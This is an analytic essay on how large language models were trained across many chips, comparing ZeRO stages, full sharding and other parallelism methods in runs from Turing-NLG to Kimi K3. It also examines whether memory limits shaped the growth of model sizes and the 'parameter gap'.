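Whether stage 3 alone is fast enough depends largely on the number of tokens per chip. In Nvidia's comparison, each chip computes at 150 teraFLOP/s and communicates at 16 GB/s. At those speeds, computation (8 operations per parameter per token) and communication (6 bytes per parameter) take equally long at about 7,000 tokens per chip. This agrees with the measurements, in which stage 3 kept up at 8,192 tokens per chip and fell behind at 4,096.

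Dividing the batch by this number gives the largest cluster that stage 3 can use efficiently. For a batch of 3 million tokens, as in the test of the 175-billion-parameter model, the limit is about 450 chips. For 17 million tokens, the critical batch size that Merrill and colleagues measured on much smaller models, it would be about 2,400. Faster links or less traffic raise the limit, and faster chips lower it. Above the limit, combining tensor, pipeline and data parallelism works better. Unlike stage 3 alone, the combination can also use more chips than there are sequences in the batch.

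Model size affects the choice of how to split a model mainly through memory. If a model fits on one chip or a few, splitting it further usually slows training on a cluster of moderate size. In Nvidia's own tests of a 5.9-billion-parameter model on 64 chips, using more data parallelism and less pipelining was always faster. Hybrid sharding within a server of eight 80 GB chips works for models of fewer than 40 billion parameters. Larger models need full sharding, model parallelism or both.

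Cutting the traffic between servers brings the largest gains on slow networks. Park and colleagues found that stage 3 ran 5.9 times as fast on two servers with a 100 Gbit/s network as with 10 Gbit/s Ethernet. Ordinary stage 3 loses little speed when links are fast and each chip processes plenty of tokens, so compression may not be worth the risk to the model's quality.

The combination also takes more work to set up. Besides rewriting the model, developers have to choose how many chips to assign to each method. Narayanan and colleagues found that a poor choice could halve the speed, even with fast links. Stage 3 needs little of this work. For the 175-billion-parameter model, the extra engineering would have cut training from 90 days to 84 on 384 chips, and from 74 days to 23 on 1,536 chips.

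## What the largest training runs used

Developers' reports on their largest models show which methods they used in full training runs. The first record-size model trained with ZeRO came from Microsoft, which had developed the method.

### Turing-NLG

Microsoft announced Turing-NLG in February 2020. With 17 billion parameters, it was the largest language model published until then, ahead of Google's T5 with 11 billion. According to Nvidia, Microsoft trained it on 16 DGX-2 servers, with 256 V100 chips in total. Microsoft's engineers used Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism to split each layer across four chips. This left 64 data-parallel copies of the model, and ZeRO stage 1 divided the optimizer states among those copies.

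With each layer split across four chips, every chip handles 4.25 billion parameters. By the memory formulas, the model states for these parameters would take 68 GB without ZeRO, twice what a V100 can hold. Stage 1 reduces this to about 18 GB. With tensor parallelism alone, Microsoft would have needed to split each layer across many more chips. A 16-way split, for example, would take 17 GB per chip.

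Microsoft reports that the coarser split allowed a batch four times as large and tripled the training speed, and that Megatron-LM alone would have needed 1,024 chips for a batch of 512 sequences. Both set-ups work out to 64 groups of chips with eight sequences each. The threefold speedup is the better measure of the gain, because developers can also reach a large batch on fewer chips by adding up gradients over several rounds before each update. Microsoft also says Megatron-LM could not run this model because its 28 attention heads do not divide evenly among 16 chips, though a similar model with 32 heads would have avoided the problem.

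Rajbhandari and colleagues report a sustained speed of 41.4 teraFLOP/s per chip, a third of the peak. The run covered about 157 billion tokens, as many as Nvidia used for its 8.3-billion-parameter model, and would have taken two and a half to three and a half weeks at that speed. In *Turing-NLG*, Rosset (2020) reports that the model beat earlier ones on many language tasks. Its perplexity on WikiText-103, a test of how well a model predicts text from Wikipedia, was 10.21, against 10.81 for Nvidia's model (lower is better). The size record lasted about three months, until OpenAI published GPT-3.

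### Large models built with other methods

Google trained T5 in 2019 with Mesh-TensorFlow, software that splits matrices across chips. T5 also used Adafactor, an optimizer that takes far less memory than Adam. A 2021 paper by Google and Berkeley researchers, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, reports that the run used 512 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 20 days.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as Turing-NLG. OpenAI's paper states that the team split the model within matrix multiplications and across layers, and trained it on V100 chips in a cluster provided by Microsoft. It does not mention ZeRO or explain how the team stored the optimizer states. The *Carbon Emissions* paper, which used data from OpenAI, reports that the run took 14.8 days on 10,000 chips at 24.6 teraFLOP/s each.

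Even with perfect memory savings, data parallelism alone could not have used all of that cluster. GPT-3's batch of 3.2 million tokens contained about 1,560 sequences, far fewer than the number of chips. OpenAI had to split the model to use every chip, which also reduced the memory needed on each one.

Google reached larger total sizes with mixture-of-experts models. GShard, a translation model from 2020, had 600 billion parameters, and Switch Transformer, from 2021, had about 1.6 trillion. Both relied on expert parallelism, which places different experts on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold its experts. Because the experts contain most of the parameters, this avoids most of the duplicate copies without ZeRO. Google trained the largest version of Switch Transformer without tensor or pipeline parallelism.

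PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, depended on the same idea as stage 3, although Google did not use Microsoft's software. Google trained it on 6,144 TPU v4 chips, split into two halves that each held a full copy of the model. Each half combined 12-way tensor parallelism with 256-way full sharding and used no pipeline. Tensor parallelism alone would have left 45 billion parameters on each chip. At 16 bits each, these take 90 GB, but a TPU v4 has only 32 GB. PaLM reached 46% utilization, higher than any earlier model in Google's comparison.

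The parameters and Adam states of Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model from 2021, took about 2.5 TB. DeepMind divided the optimizer states across devices, citing ZeRO, and also used tensor and pipeline parallelism.

### Megatron-Turing, BLOOM and OPT

Microsoft and Nvidia combined their methods in 2021 to train Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters. According to Microsoft's *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, each copy of the model occupied 280 A100 chips, with eight-way tensor parallelism inside each server and 35-way pipeline parallelism across servers. DeepSpeed handled data parallelism across the copies.

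The team tested the system on 2,240, 2,800 and 3,360 chips with a fixed batch of 1,920 sequences. Speed per chip fell from 126 to 121 and then 113 teraFLOP/s, or from 40% to 36% of the peak, counting recomputed activations. Longer idle times explain part of the decline. With one sequence per microbatch, each pipeline processes 240 microbatches per batch on the smallest cluster and 160 on the largest, so idle time rises from 14% to 21% of useful time.

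This model did not need ZeRO to fit in memory, because model parallelism already split it across 280 chips. At 16 bytes per parameter, its model states take about 30 GB of each chip's 80 GB. Using ZeRO to divide the optimizer states further would have freed memory for activations.

Two models from 2022 can be compared more closely because both had about 175 billion parameters and were trained on 80 GB A100 chips. BigScience, an international group of volunteer researchers, trained BLOOM on 384 chips with four-way tensor parallelism, 12-way pipeline parallelism and ZeRO stage 1. Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 chips with FSDP and eight-way tensor parallelism, without pipeline parallelism.

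BLOOM's training peaked at 156 teraFLOP/s per chip and OPT's at 147, so the two approaches had similar top speeds. OPT's batch of 2 million tokens left only about 2,000 tokens per chip, which would be too few for stage 3 alone on the network in Nvidia's benchmark. Tensor parallelism made that number workable because each chip had to gather only an eighth of the parameters. Full sharding was also essential to Meta's design, because without it each chip would have needed 350 GB for model states.

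### Open-weight models from 2024 to 2026

Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on up to 16,384 H100 chips. The team combined eight-way tensor parallelism and a 16-stage pipeline with FSDP, but kept the gathered parameters until the backward pass, as in stage 2. Utilization was 43% on 8,192 chips and 41% on 16,384, with the same batch of 16 million tokens. It fell to 38% when Meta trained on sequences of 131,072 tokens and split each sequence across chips (context parallelism).

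DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800 chips with a 16-stage pipeline, 64-way expert parallelism and ZeRO stage 1. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens took a reported 2.66 million chip-hours, so each chip performed about 340 trillion useful operations per second. That is 35% of the chip's peak for 16-bit arithmetic, though DeepSeek did much of the work in 8 bits, for which the peak is twice as high.

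Moonshot, another Chinese company, used a similar mix for its first trillion-parameter model. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a 16-stage pipeline, 16-way expert parallelism and ZeRO stage 1 on H800 chips. One copy of the model occupies 256 chips. Its 16-bit parameters and 32-bit gradients take about 6 TB, or 24 GB per chip. On a large cluster, ZeRO spreads the optimizer states across so many chips that they take almost no memory on each one, and all the model states need about 30 GB per chip.

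On 256 chips there is only one copy of the experts, so ZeRO cannot divide their optimizer states any further. Moonshot moves some of those states to main memory instead. The same pipeline and expert layout therefore works for small and large experiments, as long as the number of servers is a multiple of 32. In *Kimi K2.5*, Lockwood quotes a description of the same arrangement from the report on Moonshot's next model.

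Memory still influenced the design of Kimi K2. Moonshot rejected DualPipe, DeepSeek's schedule for overlapping communication with computation, because it doubles the memory needed for parameters and gradients. The activations were also too large for the chips' remaining memory, so Moonshot recomputed some, compressed others to 8 bits, and moved the rest to main memory while the chips kept computing.

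The South Korean company SK Telecom made similar choices for A.X K1, which has 519 billion parameters. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-stage pipeline, eight-way expert parallelism and no tensor parallelism, on 1,024 and later 1,536 H200 chips. Training was 174% faster with this layout than with the first one, which was slowed by network links. The software divided optimizer states among the data-parallel chips. The technical report compares the memory savings to those of stage 2, although dividing only optimizer states is stage 1.

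*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the larger memory of Nvidia's B200 chips let the team train the next model with eight pipeline stages instead of 16, which reduced idle time.

Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active (*Kimi K3*, 2026). Kimi (2026) calls it the first open model of that size. Tim Rots's independent implementation of Kimi K3 (2026) lists the training methods in Moonshot's report. They include ZeRO stage 2 inside a pipeline, with each chip's share of the gradients in main memory. This evidence is second-hand, but it suggests that Moonshot went beyond ZeRO stage 1 as its models grew.

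| Model | Year | Parameters (billion) | Chips | Division of model states | Other parallelism | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 2019 | 11 | 512 TPU v3 | – | Tensor | 37% |
| Turing-NLG | 2020 | 17 | 256 V100 | Stage 1 | Tensor (4) | 33% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 | 10,000 V100 | Undisclosed | Within and across layers | 20% |
| GShard | 2020 | 600 | 1,024 TPU v3 | – | Expert | 39% |
| Switch Transformer | 2021 | 1,600 | 1,024 TPU v3 | – | Expert | 28% |
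| Megatron-Turing | 2021 | 530 | 2,240–3,360 A100 | DeepSpeed | Tensor (8), pipeline (35) | 36–40% |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 | 4,096 TPU v3 | Stage 1 | Tensor, pipeline | 32.5% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 | 6,144 TPU v4 | Full sharding | Tensor (12) | 46% |
| OPT-175B | 2022 | 175 | 992 A100 | FSDP | Tensor (8) | Up to 47% |
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176 | 384 A100 | Stage 1 | Tensor (4), pipeline (12) | Up to 50% |
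| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 405 | Up to 16,384 H100 | FSDP, close to stage 2 | Tensor (8), pipeline (16), context | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 (37 active) | 2,048 H800 | Stage 1 | Pipeline (16), expert (64) | About 35% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1,040 (32 active) | H800 | Stage 1 | Pipeline (16), expert (16) | – |
| A.X K1 | 2026 | 519 (33 active) | 1,024–1,536 H200 | Stage 1 | Pipeline (16), expert (8) | – |
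| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1,600 (49 active) | – | Modified ZeRO | Pipeline, expert, context | – |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2,800 (104 active) | – | Stage 2 | Pipeline, expert, context | – |

*Numbers in brackets after a method give how many ways it splits the model. Utilization figures are only roughly comparable, because some count recomputed activations. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 is an estimate relative to the 16-bit peak.*

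### Stage 1 for the largest models, full sharding for smaller ones

Training runs for recent open-weight models near a trillion parameters usually divide the optimizer states (stage 1) within a mixed parallelism scheme. One reason is that, in a pipeline, stage 3 would have to gather the same layers again for every microbatch, while stage 1 communicates only around the update.

Full sharding is especially inefficient for mixture-of-experts models. At stage 3 the chips gather every parameter, but each token uses only a small fraction of them, so there is less computation to overlap with the communication. Kimi K2 has 32 times as many parameters as it uses per token, and Moonshot's network carries 50 GB/s per chip. If a chip performs 350 trillion operations per second, it would need to process about 170,000 tokens per step for its computation to take as long as stage 3's transfers. Moonshot's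 batch of 67 million tokens could therefore use only about 400 chips efficiently.

Expert parallelism moves tokens instead of parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calculates the bandwidth this needs. Sending a token of width h to an expert of inner width d takes 3h bytes, and the expert performs 6hd operations on it, or 2d operations per byte. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this is 6,144 operations per byte, so 1 GB/s of bandwidth can support about 6 trillion operations per second. The ratio depends on the width of each expert, not the number of experts.

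Many teams train smaller models with full sharding alone. The Allen Institute for AI trained its 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with FSDP, and MosaicML did the same for its 7- and 30-billion-parameter MPT models. These teams could keep ordinary PyTorch code and did not have to design a pipeline.

The boundary is not sharp, though, and the choice of method seems to depend on a team's software as well as on model size. *K2-V2* (2025), on an open 70-billion-parameter model unrelated to Moonshot's, describes tensor and data parallelism in Nvidia's software and recommends leaving out pipeline parallelism when memory is ample and the batch is small. Arcee's Trinity Large is much bigger, at 400 billion parameters, but *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says the team used a modified version of TorchTitan, PyTorch's training library, whose standard method is FSDP2. The team added expert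 parallelism inside each server.

None of this evidence covers the strongest models. OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size, hardware or training method in its 2023 report, and leading closed laboratories have published little about their training systems since. Kimi K3's developers acknowledge that it trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Stage 1 is the usual choice among large models with public reports, most of which are Chinese, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may do something else.

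### How Muon complicates the division

Many recent models use Muon instead of Adam for most of their parameters. Muon needs a whole weight matrix at once, so ZeRO can no longer split the list of parameters at arbitrary points.

Muon keeps one running average of the gradients for each matrix, M. It could use M directly as the update, but M usually pushes much harder in a few directions than in the rest. Mathematically, any matrix can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where the diagonal matrix Σ holds the strengths of the different directions. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength. Computing U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon repeats a formula called a Newton–Schulz iteration:

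M ← aM + b(MMᵀ)M + c(MMᵀ)²M

Each round changes a strength s to as + bs³ + cs⁵ and leaves the directions unchanged. DeepSeek-V4 uses ten rounds. The first eight use a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315, which raise small strengths quickly. The last two use a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5, which settle the strengths at 1.

The product MMᵀ combines every row of the matrix with every other row, so a chip with only a slice of M cannot compute its part of the update alone. But Muon needs less memory than Adam because it keeps one 32-bit average per parameter instead of two. This reduces the optimizer states from 12 bytes per parameter to 8, and the model states as a whole from 16 to 12.

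In an early solution, the chips each reassembled every matrix and performed the same calculation. *Motif 3* (2026) describes this as redundant and instead assigns each matrix to one chip, which gathers the slices, runs the iteration and sends the results back. The software works through the matrices in chunks so it can transfer one chunk while the chips compute another. Motif 3's developers also moved Muon's averages to main memory.

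DeepSeek's engineers kept each matrix whole. For the parameters outside the experts, they assigned matrices to chips so that each chip had a similar load, with at most five matrices per chip. They then padded every chip's share to the size of the largest, which usually added less than 10% to memory use. They also limited how many chips they divided the matrices among. If there were more data-parallel chips than the limit, the additional groups repeated the same updates.

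This changes how ZeRO scales. With Adam, adding chips keeps shrinking each chip's share of the optimizer states, but when matrices must stay whole, a share can't be smaller than one matrix. Mixture-of-experts models avoid most of this problem because they have thousands of fairly small matrices. DeepSeek set no limit on how many chips could share the experts' optimizer states, and found the padding there negligible.

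*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes another arrangement, from Alibaba. It assigns whole matrices according to how much computation each needs, and keeps ZeRO stage 1's layout for communication so that chips can still send gradients during the backward pass. When tensor parallelism has split a matrix, the chips first send the pieces to its owner. *DMuon-2* (November 2026) takes the network's layout into account when assigning matrices to owners.

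Muon's extra arithmetic can take up little of a large run's time. *Dion3* (2026) estimates that the standard Newton–Schulz iteration takes 2% of Kimi K2's training time. Each chip in the first pipeline stage has 216 expert matrices of its own and can process them without communication. Most other stages finish their updates while earlier stages are still computing gradients. Muon also runs only once per step, so with a batch of 67 million tokens it is a small part of the step's work. Its share of training time would be higher with a small batch, and *Dion3* warns that the share varies widely between set-ups.

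### Would models have grown as fast without ZeRO?

There is little evidence that the growth in record model sizes from 2019 to 2021 depended on ZeRO. T5, GShard and Switch Transformer used other methods. Turing-NLG would have fitted in memory with tensor parallelism across groups of 16 chips, though at about a third of the speed, according to Microsoft's measurements. Megatron-Turing's model states fitted without ZeRO's partitioning. GPT-3's case is uncertain, but its model parallelism could have provided enough memory.

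Even developers who used ZeRO often had a similarly efficient alternative. BLOOM's model states would have taken 59 GB per chip without ZeRO stage 1, compared with about 20 GB with it. Lengthening the pipeline from 12 groups to 24 would have reduced them to 29 GB without ZeRO. The 384 chips would then have formed four pipelines instead of eight, each processing twice as many sequences. With one sequence per microbatch, idle time would have risen only from 4.3% to 4.5% of the useful time. A longer pipeline also adds traffic between groups, and it can't have more groups than the model has layers, but neither would have ruled out a model of this size.

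In DeepSeek-V3, expert parallelism accounts for most of the memory savings. The 2,048 chips hold two copies of the experts, so ZeRO stage 1 can only halve the optimizer states for 654 billion of the 671 billion parameters. At 8 bytes of optimizer states per parameter, ZeRO saves roughly 11 GB per chip, most of it on the parameters outside the experts. That is useful on an 80 GB chip, but offloading could have freed a similar amount. Kimi K2 gained more from ZeRO. If the developers stored its optimizer states in 32 bits, they would take over 30 GB per chip without ZeRO, but Moonshot's set-up for 256 chips already stores them in main memory.

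PaLM and OPT are the strongest evidence that memory-efficient data parallelism mattered. Without it, neither model would have fit in memory with its chosen tensor parallelism alone, and both teams would have had to add pipeline parallelism. Other developers trained models of similar size that way, so it was possible, but it would have taken more engineering, and PaLM might not have reached the same utilization.

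Others would probably have found the idea behind ZeRO soon if Microsoft had not published it. In September 2019, a month before the first ZeRO paper, Google engineers described "weight-update sharding" in *Scale MLPerf-0.6 Models on Google TPU-v3 Pods*. Each chip updated only a share of the parameters and sent the results to the others, as in stage 1 of ZeRO. Google used it mainly to save time, but dividing the update also makes it possible to divide the optimizer states.

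These comparisons may understate ZeRO's effect because they consider only whether other designs would have fit in memory. Developers would also have had to write the software, debug it and keep it running for months. Teams with fewer engineers gained the most from avoiding that work, and some might not have trained large models at all without ZeRO. The largest developers already had specialists in model parallelism, so ZeRO is more likely to have made their runs cheaper and simpler to design than to have determined how large their models could be.

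## What the record of model sizes and training compute shows

Reports on single training runs describe the methods developers used, but not how large the models would have been without those methods. Records of many models over time can help show whether memory limited model size. If it did, sizes should cluster below some limit, and growth should speed up once a new method removes that limit.

### Growth sped up before ZeRO

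Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* (2021) compiled the sizes of 139 systems built since 1952. Language models doubled in size about every year and a half until sometime between 2016 and 2018, and every four to eight months after that. The study did not determine why growth sped up. Developers may have realized the advantages of larger models, or new designs such as the transformer, the basis of most later language models, may have made better use of size.

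Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, extended the dataset to 238 models and came closest to testing whether memory limits shaped this growth. They chose models that had over 1,000 citations, historical importance, record results or an important practical use. They measured growth in orders of magnitude, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

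| Period | Models | Growth a year (orders of magnitude) | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2018 | 109 | 0.1 | 39 months | 0.62 |
| 2018–2022, all sizes | 129 | 0.9 | 4 months | 0.31 |
| 2018–2022, up to 20 billion parameters | 102 | 0.5 | 8 months | 0.25 |
| 2018–2022, 70 billion and above | 27 | 0 | – | 0.00 |

*R² is the share of the variation in size that the trend accounts for.*

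Before mid-2018, model sizes grew by about 25% a year. Afterwards they grew almost eightfold a year, if a single trend describes all the models. Villalobos and colleagues think two groups describe them better: smaller models, which grew threefold a year, and larger ones, which showed no trend. They warn that splitting so few models into groups risks fitting noise.

ZeRO cannot have started the acceleration, because Microsoft published it in October 2019, after the acceleration began. The models of 2018 were small enough to train without it. GPT-1, with 117 million parameters, needed less than 2 GB for its model states. Growth would have stopped at around 2 billion parameters without some way to divide a model among chips, but developers had already found one. By the end of 2019, they had trained models with 8.3 billion and 11 billion parameters by splitting matrices among chips.

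Growth in training compute had already sped up in about 2015, according to previous work that Villalobos and colleagues cite. They suggest that growth in model size sped up later because large language models, which have many parameters for the compute they use, became prominent only around 2018.

### The parameter gap

Derek Jones noted on his blog, *The Shape of Code*, that a chart of model sizes had an empty range. He assumed that the models above this gap were trained on purpose-built computers with more memory. Villalobos and colleagues examined the gap and found that, since 2020, developers had published many language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and many with more than 70 billion, but few in between.

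GPT-3 opened the gap in model sizes in 2020 because it was ten times as large as any earlier language model. Later models narrowed the gap from both sides. By 2022 it lay between GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, and Chinchilla, which was 3.5 times as large with 70 billion. These bounds are the sizes of two individual models released that year, not fixed technical limits.

To check whether chance could explain the gap, Villalobos and colleagues used a simple model in which sizes grow exponentially and individual systems scatter around the trend:

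log(s) = βt + ε

Here s is a system's size, t its year, β the growth rate and ε random noise from a bell curve. The team fitted the growth rate and the amount of noise to the real data. They then ran 10,000 simulations, each drawing 238 random sizes on the real publication dates, and measured the widest size gap in each with at least ten systems on either side. They estimated the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at about 1 in 100,000.

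That figure is less reliable than it looks. Ten thousand simulations are too few to measure such a small probability by counting, so the estimate must depend on extrapolation. The simulation also treats all 238 systems alike, although no vision or game-playing system had reached 70 billion parameters. It can place simulated versions of these systems between 20 and 70 billion parameters, where real ones were unlikely to fall, and this makes the real gap look more surprising than it is.

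For the 71 language models alone, the probability is 0.02. Wide empty ranges arise by chance more often when there are fewer models. Only 12 of the 71 lie above the gap, and without three of them it would not have met the test's definition of a gap. In the category that includes speech and multimodal systems, the probability is 0.23, which is easily compatible with chance. Villalobos and colleagues also ran the test after Jones had noticed the gap, and people who search data for patterns will find some that arose by chance.

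Some models in this range are missing from the dataset. It includes only the largest model from each paper, which excludes versions of HyperCLOVA with 39 billion parameters, PaLM with 62 billion and FLAN with 68 billion. A 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic did not meet the inclusion criteria. Several developers could therefore train models of this size, although most of these models were smaller versions of a larger one for which the team had already done the engineering.

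### A parallelism threshold or a race with GPT-3

Memory limits could explain the gap by creating what Villalobos and colleagues call a parallelism threshold. With ordinary training methods, a model of 1 to 2 billion parameters fits on one chip. Splitting the model among the 8 or 16 chips of a server raises the limit to about 20 billion. They knew of two ways to go further. Offloading to main memory keeps the model on one server but, as far as they knew, greatly lowers hardware utilization. Splitting the model across servers requires rewriting much of the code, and the links between servers are slower.

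A team that passes 20 billion parameters has to do this engineering only once, whatever the final size. Going from 20 to 40 billion may therefore take more effort than going from 40 to 60 billion. A team willing to do the work has a reason to build a much larger model, which would leave few models just above 20 billion.

These options leave out sharded data parallelism across servers. Villalobos and colleagues mention sharding only to say that the limit for one chip assumes none. But ZeRO stage 3 and FSDP work across any number of servers and leave the model's code almost unchanged. PaLM and OPT-175B, two of the models above the gap in their list, used full sharding.

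With stage 3, passing 20 billion parameters takes much less engineering. A model with 40 billion parameters has 640 GB of model states, or less than 2 GB per chip on 384 chips. In Nvidia's 2021 tests with that many chips, stage 3 alone was almost as fast as the best combination of methods. Nvidia estimated that training a model with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens would take 90 days. Scaling that down by model size gives about three weeks for a model with 40 billion parameters. The developer would still need a large cluster with a fast network.

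DeepSpeed included stage 3 by 2021, but the gap remained in mid-2022. If the effort of rewriting code had been the main cause of the gap, the new software should have begun to fill it by then. But developers may have needed more than a year to adopt the software and finish training large models with it.

The rival explanation is that developers wanted to beat GPT-3. To do so, they needed a model of similar size or a new insight that made a smaller one competitive. Other teams had little reason to pay for more than 20 billion parameters. Most models above the gap did set records for generating English or Chinese text. Those below it mostly had other purposes, such as understanding text, generating Arabic or Japanese, or testing a new algorithm.

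This explanation implies that a gap should follow every large jump in size, but none followed Word2Vec, an earlier system that represents words as lists of numbers. Word2Vec was also ten times as large as previous language models. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have been different because its size made training much more expensive, and because by 2020 scaling laws had given developers more reason to expect larger models to perform better.

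Their evidence counts against several other explanations:

- Purpose-built computers, Jones's explanation, do not fit because most models on both sides of the gap ran on types of chips that anyone could rent.
- Unequal budgets could explain why small teams stayed below the gap. They do not explain why large companies trained models below and above it but hardly any within it.
- The memory needed to run a finished model may have mattered to some teams. EleutherAI, an open research group, said it stopped at 20 billion parameters partly because a model of that size can run on one chip. But Meta and BigScience also wanted to make their models widely available, and they chose sizes that need several chips.

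Villalobos and colleagues also asked practitioners how they had chosen the sizes of their models. None of those who replied explicitly named the training threshold as a major factor. This evidence is indirect, because developers may take such a limit for granted and not mention it.

Villalobos and colleagues concluded that the race with GPT-3 fits the evidence best, but they were not confident that it explains the whole gap. They were fairly sure that the threshold exists but less sure that crossing it cost enough to matter. Their shorter online summary names both explanations as the most consistent with the evidence and does not repeat this doubt. If the longer analysis is right, competition contributed more to the gap than memory did.

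### How the predictions have fared

Villalobos and colleagues expected the gap to disappear within a couple of years, and it did. NLLB, Meta's 55-billion-parameter translation model, came out the day after they published. Epoch AI's data on open models then list LLaMA (65 billion) and Falcon (40 billion) in early 2023, followed by Yi (34 billion) and Mixtral (47 billion) late that year. Newer hardware has also raised the threshold. In theory, a server with eight 192 GB chips can hold the model states of 96 billion parameters, enough to cover the whole of the old gap.

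They also predicted that after a sudden jump in size, smaller models would stop competing at the same tasks. But by December 2024, models with 70 and 123 billion parameters outperformed the original GPT-4, as Erdil (2024) points out in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*. He puts GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed.

Third, they predicted that hardware might limit model size before it limited compute. They noted that Nvidia had used 3,072 chips for a trillion-parameter model and that Summit, then the fourth-fastest supercomputer, had 27,648. From this they inferred that dense models beyond 10 trillion parameters would probably need larger computers, links between supercomputers, or memory outside the chips.

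This overstates the memory problem. Nvidia used 3,072 chips for speed. If model states could fill all of the memory, 200 of its 80 GB chips could hold those of a model with a trillion parameters, and 2,000 could hold those of a model with 10 trillion. Alibaba had already trained a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters on 512 chips in 2021, with the help of offloading.

For a dense model of that size, compute is the harder limit. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations, over 300 times the training compute of Llama 3.1. No developer has published a dense model close to 10 trillion parameters, so the prediction remains untested.

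The single trend of 0.9 orders of magnitude a year did not last. If it had continued from PaLM's 540 billion parameters in April 2022, model size would have reached about 3,600 trillion parameters by July 2026. Kimi K3, released that month, has 2.8 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues had good reason to treat the largest models as a separate group without a trend.

### Chinchilla and the move toward more data

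*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published by DeepMind researchers in March 2022, changed the standard advice on how to use training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that developers should increase parameters and training tokens at about the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most added compute to make models larger.

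Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how large each update is and normally falls during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, so results from early in a run, when the learning rate was still high, understated how well a model could perform when trained on less text.

To test the new rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher and GPT-3 on most tests.

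Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. Training a model with N parameters on 20N tokens takes C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations, so the best model size for a given compute C is N = √(C/120). According to Jones, GPT-3's training used 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days, or about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. For that much compute, the rule recommends a model with 51 billion parameters, trained on about a trillion tokens. That size lies inside the parameter gap, so the rule gave developers a reason to train models in that gap even if parallelism methods hadn't changed.

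The Chinchilla rule also made memory less of a constraint. A 51-billion-parameter model has about 0.8 TB of model states, compared with GPT-3's 2.8 TB. With 100 times the compute, a model would be about 25 times as large under Kaplan and colleagues' advice, but 10 times as large under the Chinchilla rule.

Developers then went beyond 20 tokens per parameter. A smaller model costs less to run, so a company with many users can save money by training it for longer than the rule recommends. Most of these figures come from Epoch AI's data:

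| Model | Year | Parameters (billion) | Tokens (trillion) | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (10²³ FLOP) | Model states (TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176 | 0.38 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 | 1.4 | 20 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 70 | 2 | 29 | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 70 | 15 | 214 | 79 | 1.1 |
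| Qwen2.5 | 2024 | 32.5 | 18 | 554 | 35 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 405 | 15.6 | 39 | 380 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 (37 active) | 14.8 | 22 | 34 | 10.7 |

*Model states at 16 bytes per parameter.*

Meta used ten times as much compute for Llama 3 as for Llama 2 without increasing the size of its largest model. Llama 3 took 25 times as much compute as GPT-3 but only 40% as much memory for model states. Across open-weight models, the number of training tokens per active parameter has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

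Mixture-of-experts models reversed part of this saving. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter but only 22 per total parameter, and memory depends on the total number of parameters. Training it took less than a tenth of Llama 3.1's compute but 1.6 times as much memory for model states.

### Frontier model sizes since GPT-4

Erdil estimated in December 2024 that the leading closed models had become much smaller than GPT-4. He inferred their sizes from speed and price, because larger models cost more to run and produce text more slowly. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 but $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also produced 100 to 150 tokens per second, compared with at most about 55 for GPT-4 Turbo, an intermediate version. He put GPT-4o at about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 400 billion. The estimate for GPT-4o could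 be wrong by a factor of two.

He attributes the decline to the Chinchilla result, the cost of serving many more users, and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. He also names reasoning models, which produce a lot of text for each answer and so benefit from being cheap to run, and synthetic data, which lets developers use compute to make better training text. He does not list training memory as a reason.

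Erdil did not expect the decline to continue. He gave an 80% probability that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% probability that further growth in the three years after their release would be less than tenfold.

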